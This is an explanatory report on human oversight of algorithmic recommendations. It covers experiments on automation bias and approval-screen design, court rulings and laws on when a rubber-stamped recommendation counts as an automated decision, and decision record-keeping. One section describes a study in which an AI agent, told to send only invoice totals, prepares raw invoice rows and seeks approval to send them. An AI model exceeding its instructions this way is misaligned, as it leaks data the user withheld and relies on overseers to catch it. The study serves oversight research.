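*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the results. When clinicians had to give written reasons, their antibiotic prescribing rate at these visits fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent, according to MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. But the control group's rate also fell, from 24.1 to 13.1 percent, possibly because all the clinicians had taken a short course on the guidelines. The requirement therefore accounts for only about seven points of the 18-point drop. Regular emails comparing clinicians with the best performers lowered the rate by about five points more than in the control group.

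A smaller pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why the control group matters. The overall prescribing rate for these diagnoses fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent, but the pilot found no significant effect of written reasons or of the other two measures tested. With only 28 clinicians, it could easily have missed a real effect.

Persell and colleagues intended the requirement to change the default, so that clinicians had to justify prescribing an antibiotic but not withholding one. The researchers expected this to work partly because people regret harm from acting more than harm from failing to act. The default was sensible, since antibiotics don't help with most of these infections, and the alert stayed off for patients whose other conditions might justify an antibiotic.

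A review screen that requires reasons only for overrides favors every recommendation equally, including the wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer later loses ten minutes to a wrong outcome, and writing a reason takes three. If *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer can expect to lose an average of 10*p* minutes by accepting it and 10(1 − *p*) by overriding it. Whichever choice requires a reason takes three minutes more.

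| Reason required for | Reviewer overrides when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Neither choice, or both | 50% |
| Overrides only | 65% |
| Acceptances only | 35% |

A reviewer who thinks a recommendation is 60 percent likely to be wrong will therefore leave it in place if only overrides need a reason. Privacy International says the Home Office's IPIC tool has this requirement, which resembles the extra typing that discouraged corrections in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Requiring a reason for both choices removes the advantage of accepting the recommendation but adds three minutes to every case.

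### Written reasons for every decision

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested a requirement to give reasons for both accepting and rejecting AI suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggested improvements from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. For example, one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another also wrote a brief reason for each decision.

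| | No reasons | A reason for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 65 | 64 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The fall in accepted flaws was much larger than chance would explain, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The requirement seems to have helped students tell good suggestions from bad ones, whereas Beck and colleagues' typing rule made people accept more of both.

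The researchers had assigned 65 students to give reasons, but one didn't finish. A third group of 66 first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions. Because of a technical error, students who chose "some" couldn't then select more than one suggestion, so the researchers used only this group's first choice. The error didn't affect the comparison in the table. Of the 62 students in the third group who finished, 20 (32 percent) accepted everything, compared with 31 percent of students who decided on each suggestion separately without giving reasons, so extra clicks alone probably don't make people more selective.

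Tao and colleagues attribute the improvement to asking for reasons, but they acknowledge that students who wrote reasons spent longer on the task, and that the request may have led them to suspect that some suggestions were bad. To separate these explanations, another group would have to write something unrelated to the decision for the same length of time.

Many of the reasons were superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Only 14 of the students who rejected the dubious theory questioned whether it was true. More objected that it contradicted or didn't fit their argument, which they could also have said of a genuine theory. An auditor who read these reasons would find poor explanations for right decisions as well as for wrong ones.

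Students who didn't accept every suggestion took a median of about five minutes over the eight decisions when they had to give reasons and two minutes when they didn't, a difference of about 22 seconds per decision. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so the requirement prevented one error for every three minutes of extra work. If the same acceptance rates held in an office where 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers would spend about six extra hours to prevent 12 errors, or half an hour per error. Reviewers might also give less thought to their reasons after months of writing them, which a single class exercise can't test.

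### Warnings and responsibility

An organisation can also change the instructions instead of the screen. *Check the box!* (2023) describes two flight-simulator studies that Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues published in 2000. In one, participants made responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated aid more and made better decisions. In the other, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which supports Cummings's doubts about second signatures. Participants taught about automation bias did better than those only prompted to verify the aid.

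The evidence on accountability was already mixed, because varying it had made no significant difference in the 1998 experiment with professional pilots. The 2023 study tested a warning and a statement of responsibility on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a simulated AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. Some participants read the warning, which said that such systems make errors and told participants to check the ratings. Others read the statement of responsibility, which said that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

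| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to open more of the detailed pages and rate their decisions more highly, but they didn't choose significantly better applicants. Their own reports to a manager would probably have been too favourable. However, people with basic instructions already chose correctly more than 80% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

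Participants in the responsibility group said they felt more responsible, but they didn't check significantly more than those given basic instructions. *Check the box!* offers one explanation, based on earlier research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome. If that is right, it is better to ask reviewers which documents they checked than whether they take responsibility for the decision.

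### Judging before seeing the advice

If reviewers have to decide before they see the recommendation, it can't influence their first judgement. Psychologists call a step like this, which interrupts a quick reaction, a cognitive forcing function. Tao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that people adopt an AI's suggestions more critically when they come late or only on request. A delay is weaker than a required first judgement, because a reviewer can wait for the suggestion to appear.

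The main benefit of a first judgement is that agreement means something. Suppose a tool is right in 90 percent of yes-or-no cases and an unaided reviewer in 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 cases, the results would be:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 72 | 8 |
| Reviewer wrong | 18 | 2 |

The tool and the reviewer agree in 74 cases, and 72 of those answers are right. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that an answer is right if the reviewer had seen the recommendation first. It would also be weaker evidence if both had worked from the same incomplete file, because they would share more errors.

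The 26 disagreements are harder to resolve, because the tool is right in 18 of them and reviewers may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

This design also requires a full unaided review of every case. At three minutes each, 1,000 cases would take 50 hours. However, reviewers may find the work more satisfying. *Check the box!* (Langer et al., 2021) reports that people who saw an automated ranking before assessing the applicants were less satisfied with their decisions than those who assessed the applicants first.

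### Giving people only the doubtful cases

An organisation can also let the system decide the cases where people are likely to make the result worse. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) presents a way to identify those cases.

Researchers had 1,501 people each judge whether 30 statements were true while seeing an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They had calibrated the estimates, so about 80 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were true. Participants could look things up and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

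If the AI's estimate that a statement is true is *x*, the AI alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers call the probability that a person who has seen the estimate is right *V*(*x*). The person should decide only when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

The researchers estimated *V*(*x*) from the participants' answers. The table gives three examples.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Right if the AI decides | Right if a person decides after seeing it |
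|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People improved on the AI when its estimate was between 33 and 69 percent, and did worse outside that range. The researchers used these results to predict the accuracy of several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, every case | No AI estimate | 67.3% |
| The AI, every case | – | 73.3% |
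| People, every case | One of three broad estimates | 73.2% |
| People, every case | The exact estimate | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | No individual estimate | 74.8% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | The exact estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment tested all of these designs except the one in which the AI decides everything, and the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest had a predicted benefit of only 0.3 points. Full disclosure was narrowly the best policy for the cases people decided, although the theory of withholding recommendations suggests that hiding some advice can improve decisions.

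People in this experiment deferred too little to the AI. They trusted their own information too much, and 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40 percent less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50 percent chance of being true. The screen had no pre-selected answer, so the results might differ on one that did.

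Allegheny County's child welfare tool is somewhat similar to the policy that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, but supervisors can override the tool's presets, while under the policy nobody would look at cases with confident predictions. The county also couldn't adopt the experiment's cut-offs, because a score of 18 out of 20 isn't a calibrated probability.

The main drawback of this policy is that people never see the AI's confident mistakes. Among statements rated 81 percent likely to be true, 19 in 100 are false, and the AI would approve all 19. The accuracy figures also count both kinds of mistake equally, which would be wrong for an office where a needless refusal does more harm than a needless payment.

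The division of work also depends on how good the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, the best policy would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate on this task than letting the AI decide everything.

### Better evidence on the approval screen

Even careful reviewers can approve a bad request if the evidence against it isn't on the screen. For example, a user tells an AI agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the reviewer can spot the problem only by checking an earlier step.

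Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four approval screens for such requests with 80 unpaid volunteers. The first screen briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice rows. The statement didn't say whether this broke the user's instruction. Each volunteer used one screen to decide on six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

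| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last step, which only reorganised that information, was associated with a further drop of about eight points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a 20-point drop to a four-point rise. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen, perhaps because one sentence was too short to explain a long chain.

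Half of the requests in the study were harmful, presumably a far larger share than most users face. If 50 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the fourth screen would stop about 15 more harmful actions, but it would also block about 55 more legitimate ones and add nearly five hours of work.

Reviewers using the fourth screen might also trust a statement that is wrong. The statements in the study were correct, but software that misses a step would produce a reassuring statement about a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement to the steps it is based on, and recommend testing whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

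An approval screen could also ask people to give a reason before they approve an agent's action. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this, and the closest evidence is the experiment with students. Because many of the students' reasons were empty, a specific question such as "What will the auditor receive?" might work better than a general request for a reason. Someone who had seen only the short description couldn't answer that question reliably, so the screen would also have to show the evidence.

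### The designs compared

| Design | Test | Main result | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Patel and colleagues | 4.1 points more patients prescribed a statin, but possibly no effect | Many physicians never opened the list |
| Reasons for overrides only | Meeker and colleagues | Antibiotic rate fell about 7 points more than in the control group | Strengthens the default even when it is wrong |
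| Reasons for every decision | Tao and colleagues | Accepted flaws fell from 65% to 41% | About 22 seconds per decision, and many empty reasons |
| Error warning | *Check the box!* | More checking, no clear gain in correct choices | People rated their decisions more highly |
| Judging first | Buçinca and colleagues | More critical use of suggestions when advice was delayed or on request | A full unaided review of every case |
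| AI decides confident cases | Agarwal and colleagues | Predicted accuracy of 75.1%, against 73.5% if people decide everything | Nobody sees confident mistakes |
| More evidence on the approval screen | Hossain and colleagues | Harmful approvals fell from 55% to 24% | Decisions took twice as long |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the share of wrong recommendations differed so much. An office could combine designs. If its system decided 700 of 1,000 cases and reviewers wrote reasons for the other 300, writing the reasons would take less than two extra hours instead of six. Those 300 would be the doubtful cases, where a larger share of recommendations is likely to be wrong, so each hour of writing should prevent more errors.

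## When the law treats a recommendation as the decision

If an office lets its system decide the 700 cases where the system's confidence is high and gives staff the other 300, it has clearly automated most of its decisions. The legal position is less obvious if a staff member is named on all 1,000. Laws on automated decisions usually stop applying, or impose lighter requirements, once a person is sufficiently involved, so each law needs a test of how much that person must do. These tests vary widely, and under one of them a chance to object is enough, even if nobody objects.

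### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. In practice, it bans organisations from automating such a decision unless a contract makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

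The word "solely" seems to offer a fourth way out, which is to have an employee sign off each result. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), made that harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) recounts that a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it used or how much each one counted, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

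SCHUFA's score predicted whether someone would repay, without specifying what the lender should do. The Court still held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability and that the calculation was automated. It also found that the score significantly affected OQ because, according to the referring German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

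In the second step, the Court looked for human involvement in the score's calculation, not in the bank's refusal. If a bank employee had signed every refusal but almost always followed the score, the signature would presumably have made no difference.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't have that information.

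### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and merely information at another, and the credit agency may not know which.

It is also unclear which cases to count. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with low scores. It refuses 97 of those, and it also refuses 300 of the other 900 for other reasons. The outcome matches the score in 97 percent of the low-scoring applications, but in only 69.7 percent of all applications. The Court relied on what happened to people with low scores, so this bank probably draws strongly on the score. If it had refused only 70 of the 100, it would be unclear whether it did.

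A bank might also check each application carefully and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Calling those refusals automated would be odd, but the SCHUFA ruling doesn't explain whether careful review by the bank would have changed the court's conclusion.

The ruling may also not extend to an organisation that produces its own recommendations. The gap that worried the Court arises because one company has the score's details and another refuses the loan. A benefits office that runs its own model has the details and also makes the decision. But a recommendation to refuse is closer to a refusal than a credit score is, so the argument for treating it as the decision is at least as good.

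### Two signatures in Kraków

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It took a more direct approach, asking what the people in the process had actually done.

Uber deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that these were human decisions, because specialist staff in Kraków investigated the signs and two of them had to agree before a driver lost the account for good. A lower court accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it. Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had, and the staff hadn't heard the drivers' side, so the court concluded that their involvement was little more than a symbolic act.

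In the Ola case, the court also treated a fraud-probability score and an earnings profile as automated decisions, because they could affect the work a driver received. This anticipated the SCHUFA ruling, since the score and profile were likewise predictions and descriptions rather than instructions.

The Uber case is closer than SCHUFA to the ordinary review screen because an employee of the same organisation approved what the software proposed. The ruling also puts pressure on the organisation to prove its case. Uber said that two people had agreed, and it lost partly because it could not show what they had based their agreement on.

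Regulators have since pursued the easier case, in which no person reviewed the decision. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud, and for permanently deactivating those whose ratings stayed low, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The fine was almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, and Uber has appealed. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, which describes the case without naming the company, reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 people. The article advises other businesses that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human intervention.

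### A letter with no decision behind it

Australian judges have considered whether an automated process with too little human thought in it produces a decision at all.

In 2014 an officer at the Australian Taxation Office entered details about a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, into a template system. The system generated a letter offering to accept about A$839,000 by the end of January 2015 and stating that this sum included the interest on his debt. The officer did not consider the letter's wording before it went out. Mr Pintarich paid, but the tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

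In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of three Federal Court judges ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision normally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had concluded that Mr Pintarich should be let off the interest, so he had no decision to rely on. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the law had to adapt to agencies increasingly making decisions without a human mind behind each one, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

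Under the majority's approach, a lapse is probably no decision, because nobody forms a view about the case before the deadline passes. A one-click acceptance is harder to classify, because the reviewer has at least formed the intention to accept whatever the system proposed, and a court might or might not regard that as reaching a conclusion. If it did not, a claimant who had been refused might be glad, while one who had been promised payment would be in Mr Pintarich's position.

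Legislators can settle whether a decision exists by providing that a computer's output counts as the agency's own decision, as Australia's social security law does, but such a provision doesn't require anyone to have looked at the case.

### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has replaced it. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

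Failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. An organisation can generally make significant decisions automatically if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A benefits office that refuses a disability claim with one click may therefore have broken the law, but for a claim involving no sensitive data, it may only have to offer these safeguards. The Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose their existing right in all cases without sensitive data. That is a real loss, but organisations may also have less reason to stage a token review, because they no longer have to find one of three narrow exceptions if they admit that a process is automated.

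The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The data protection regulator, the ICO, proposes a definition in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome,
- be able to influence that outcome,
- have the discretion and authority to change it,
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and
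- take the relevant data into account.

The ICO wants this review for every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, so a right to complain afterwards doesn't turn an automated refusal into a human one. Under approval by exception, where a reviewer opens some cases and lets the rest take effect at the deadline, the rest are therefore fairly clearly automated, however freely the reviewer chose which ones to open.

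The draft could also exclude many defaults because the ICO doesn't regard a system as making a decision when it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Microsoft's recommendation to remove anyone who has been inactive for 30 days looks much like this kind of rule. The exclusion makes sense for identifying who chose the policy, but it doesn't establish whether anyone considered the individual case.

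Consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to issue final guidance that summer, and a code of practice that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether one-click approval is sufficient.

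For MI5 and the other intelligence services, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a much looser test. A decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If a reviewer has that opportunity but never opens the file, the decision still doesn't count as entirely automated.

The two tests give different results for the hypothetical office with 1,000 cases a day, where reviewers opened the evidence in 120, clicked through 700 and let 180 lapse. Under the draft guidance, 880 of the decisions would count as automated. Under the intelligence services' test, possibly none would, although the opportunity to object was largely theoretical in the 180 cases that nobody had time to open.

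### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Under the text quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

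One-click acceptance and a lapse both fail the second requirement, even if the reviewer is an expert with full authority. The requirement to consider other relevant information is useful because someone who rereads only the recommendation, however slowly, has not met it.

State officials approved the regulations in September 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including those about hiring, lending and housing, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Failing the test doesn't make a decision unlawful, but the business must then notify people, explain the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

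A business can avoid these duties by properly involving people in its decisions. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect this to mean giving the work to relatively senior staff, because they have the authority to change decisions. But if three managers take over from thirty clerks, each will have ten times as many cases as a clerk did and could end up accepting recommendations without properly considering them.

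### The EU AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to make it possible for people to oversee them. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act highlights this tendency particularly for systems that give people recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

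These rules don't set a test for when a decision counts as human. An employee who accepts a recommendation with one click doesn't breach Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and preselecting the recommendation isn't a breach in itself. A regulator could object if overriding the recommendation were impractical, for instance because the system gave people only 30 seconds to read a 20-page file before it acted.

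Awareness is also a modest remedy, since the error warning in *Check the box!* didn't clearly improve people's choices, though training may do more.

The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in the meantime.

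### Denied claims and dismissed workers

Some American states regulate particular decisions instead. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since 1 July 2026, applies when a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for prior approval on grounds of medical necessity. A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. "Any other source" includes a colleague or a printed list as well as an AI, so the rule applies whatever kind of software the insurer uses. If doctors signed off refusals in batches without opening the files, as former employees said Cigna's did, the insurer would struggle to call that individual review.

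The Arizona rule applies only to refusals. An insurer can still pay claims automatically, and if a claim goes unanswered, it can pay the claim by default but cannot refuse it by default. Few other rules distinguish so clearly between defaulting to approval and defaulting to refusal, though the insurer bears the cost of any invalid claims it pays this way.

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, restricts how employers use automated systems in decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The office of its sponsor, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it the first law of its kind in the country. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer may not use output that this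 person can't corroborate or finds misleading. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on such a system and that a human corroborated the result.

A dismissal would be unlawful if the manager confirmed it with one click or if it took effect because the manager didn't respond, since in neither case has the manager corroborated the system's output. Cases where the manager does check are harder, because SB 947 lets the reviewer corroborate the output using the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse system flags a worker as slow because her scanner was faulty. A manager who checks the scanner records will see the same slow times. Her personnel file or a conversation with her supervisor might reveal the fault, and the law accepts both as evidence, but it lets the employer choose which evidence to use.

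The legislature didn't define "primarily," which could have made the law easy to avoid. It partly addressed this problem by shifting the burden of proof to the employer once someone shows that the employer used an automated system. The employer must then prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This is fair because the employer is the one who knows what the manager read.

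The final version is narrower than earlier drafts. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages, changed "worker" to "employee", and dropped most references to "deactivation", the term for what happened to the Uber drivers. The bill now leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, and courts can also award punitive damages. Drivers who count as independent contractors would presumably not be protected by the bill.

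### One click and no click

The table shows how each test applies when a reviewer accepts a recommendation without opening the evidence, and when nobody responds and the recommendation takes effect. It assumes that the rule covers the type of decision being made. Several entries are predictions because courts have not yet interpreted most of these rules.

| Rule | Applies from | One click, evidence unopened | No response before the deadline |
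|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Probably automated | Automated |
| UK Act, general test | February 2026 | Probably automated | Automated |
| UK Act, intelligence services | February 2026 | Not automated | Probably not automated |
| California privacy regulations | January 2027 | Automated | Automated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 or August 2028 | No test, but the design must allow an override | The same |
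| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | Unlawful if it refuses care | Unlawful if it refuses care |
| California SB 947 | July 2027 | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| *Pintarich*, Australia | Decided in 2018 | Unclear | Probably no decision at all |

Under most of the rules that set a test, a person's name on a one-click approval would thus not be enough to show that the person made the decision. But it is hard to find out that an approval took only one click, because organisations rarely volunteer this.

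An employer may not know whether its recruitment tool is supporting decisions or making them. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many of them described their tools as supporting decisions, although humans often had no meaningful involvement in practice.

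### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks rules of this kind are mistaken in principle. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do what the policies require, because they follow bad recommendations, override good ones and are poor at telling which is which. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise struggle to defend, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee is blamed instead of the people who bought or built the tool. The Army board did much the same when it recommended reprimanding an officer over the Patriot shootdown of an F-18.

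Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and produce evidence that its staff can supervise it as proposed. The public would then have a say before the tool went into use.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) also worries that policymakers confuse a person's presence with that person's judgement. In his own research, assistance that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, after which people missed even obvious errors. If that is typical, a reviewer who passes a competence test in the first week might fail it in the sixth month. But Spatola wants to repair human oversight by testing whether staff still notice failures after long exposure and by making sure they can use their power to override.

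The reply to Green is that the law can require more than a human's presence, and courts and regulators can check compliance. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for UK public bodies, calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent. Outsiders can investigate much of this, including whether a clerk may override a recommendation without a supervisor's signature, what training the clerk had, and how many cases arrive in an hour. The Amsterdam appeal court asked questions of this sort and wasn't satisfied with the answers. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time per case, but a regulator hardly needs one to judge that an average of 1.2 seconds is too short.

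The ICO's five criteria address sham review well. They answer Green's first objection less convincingly, because a reviewer can have authority, time and training and still miss errors. The professional pilots who followed a false fire alert also had authority and training. An office whose reviewers catch 15 percent of planted errors could meet all five criteria.

But if abolishing the rules let organisations automate freely and left people only a right to object afterwards, most errors would stand, because few people object. A regulator could instead adopt part of Green's proposal and require an office that relies on human review to report what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. An office that reported 15 percent would then have to improve the review or justify the tool without relying on the review.

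## How records should say who decided

Most of the legal tests depend partly on whether a reviewer looked at the evidence before accepting a recommendation. In the hypothetical office with 1,000 cases a day, nobody could tell from the records, because they contain only an outcome, a name and a time. They leave out which outcome the form had pre-selected, which documents the reviewer opened and whether the deadline passed first.

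### Four claims under one name

Suppose the office handles benefit claims, and its records for one caseworker include these entries.

| Claim | Outcome | Decided by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 411 | Pay | J. Malik | 10:14 |
| 412 | Refuse | J. Malik | 10:26 |
| 413 | Refuse | J. Malik | 10:27 |
| 414 | Refuse | J. Malik | 17:00 |

The system recommended refusing all four claims, and each form opened with "refuse" already selected. Malik opened the payslips for claims 411 and 412. She changed the outcome of claim 411 and agreed with the refusal of claim 412. She accepted the refusal of claim 413 with one click, and she never reached claim 414, which the system refused at the deadline. The entry for claim 414 is false, and the entry for claim 413 may also be false, depending on what counts as a decision.

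Fuller entries would separate the four events.

| Field | 411: changed | 412: confirmed | 413: one click | 414: lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Evidence opened | Payslips, 10:05 | Payslips, 10:16 | None | None |
| Action | Submitted "pay", 10:14 | Submitted "refuse", 10:26 | Submitted "refuse", 10:27 | None by 17:00 |
| Reason | "Hours cut in May" | "Income over the limit" | None given | None |
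| Who or what decided | J. Malik changed the recommended outcome | J. Malik confirmed the recommended outcome after opening the evidence | J. Malik accepted the recommended outcome without opening the evidence | The case system applied the recommendation under lapse rule 3, which the head of claims set on 2 March |

The entry for claim 413 describes what Malik did without calling it a decision. Courts and regulators may disagree about whether such a click counts as a decision, but the description is true either way.

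The entry for claim 414 shouldn't name Malik as the decider, because she did nothing. Naming only the system would be accurate but of little use to the claimant, who can't ask software why it treats silence as a refusal. The head of claims chose that rule and can explain or change it. She probably never heard of claim 414, so the entry shouldn't suggest that she considered it. It records that she chose the rule and the system applied it.

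Malik's name can still appear in a separate "assigned to" field, along with the number of claims she had that day. If she had 480 claims in eight hours, her workload largely explains the lapse.

### Choosing the fields

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) defines a decision record as sufficient if it is true and a reader can use it, with the items it cites, to explain the outcome, see what the outcome can be relied on for, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four purposes by asking what a reader could no longer do if the record left a question unanswered.

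The same test helps an office choose its fields.

| Field | Entry for claim 414 | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Claims model 4.2 | Whether a fault found later affected this claim |
| Inputs | Income and hours as they stood that day | Whether the model used wrong or outdated figures |
| Exact output | Score 0.71, "refuse" | Whether the claim was borderline |
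| Recommendation rule | Refuse at 0.70 or above | How the score became a refusal |
| Pre-selected outcome | "Refuse" | Whether Malik would have had to change the form to pay the claim |
| Evidence opened | None | Whether anyone had the payslips on screen |
| Action and time | None by 17:00 | Whether a person or the deadline triggered the refusal |
| Reason | None | What a reviewer relied on |
| Authority for the default | Lapse rule 3, head of claims | Whom to ask to change the rule |

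The office needs to keep the inputs as they were at the time, or a reliable way to retrieve them. A link to the claimant's current income record would mislead an auditor if the claimant had since found a job.

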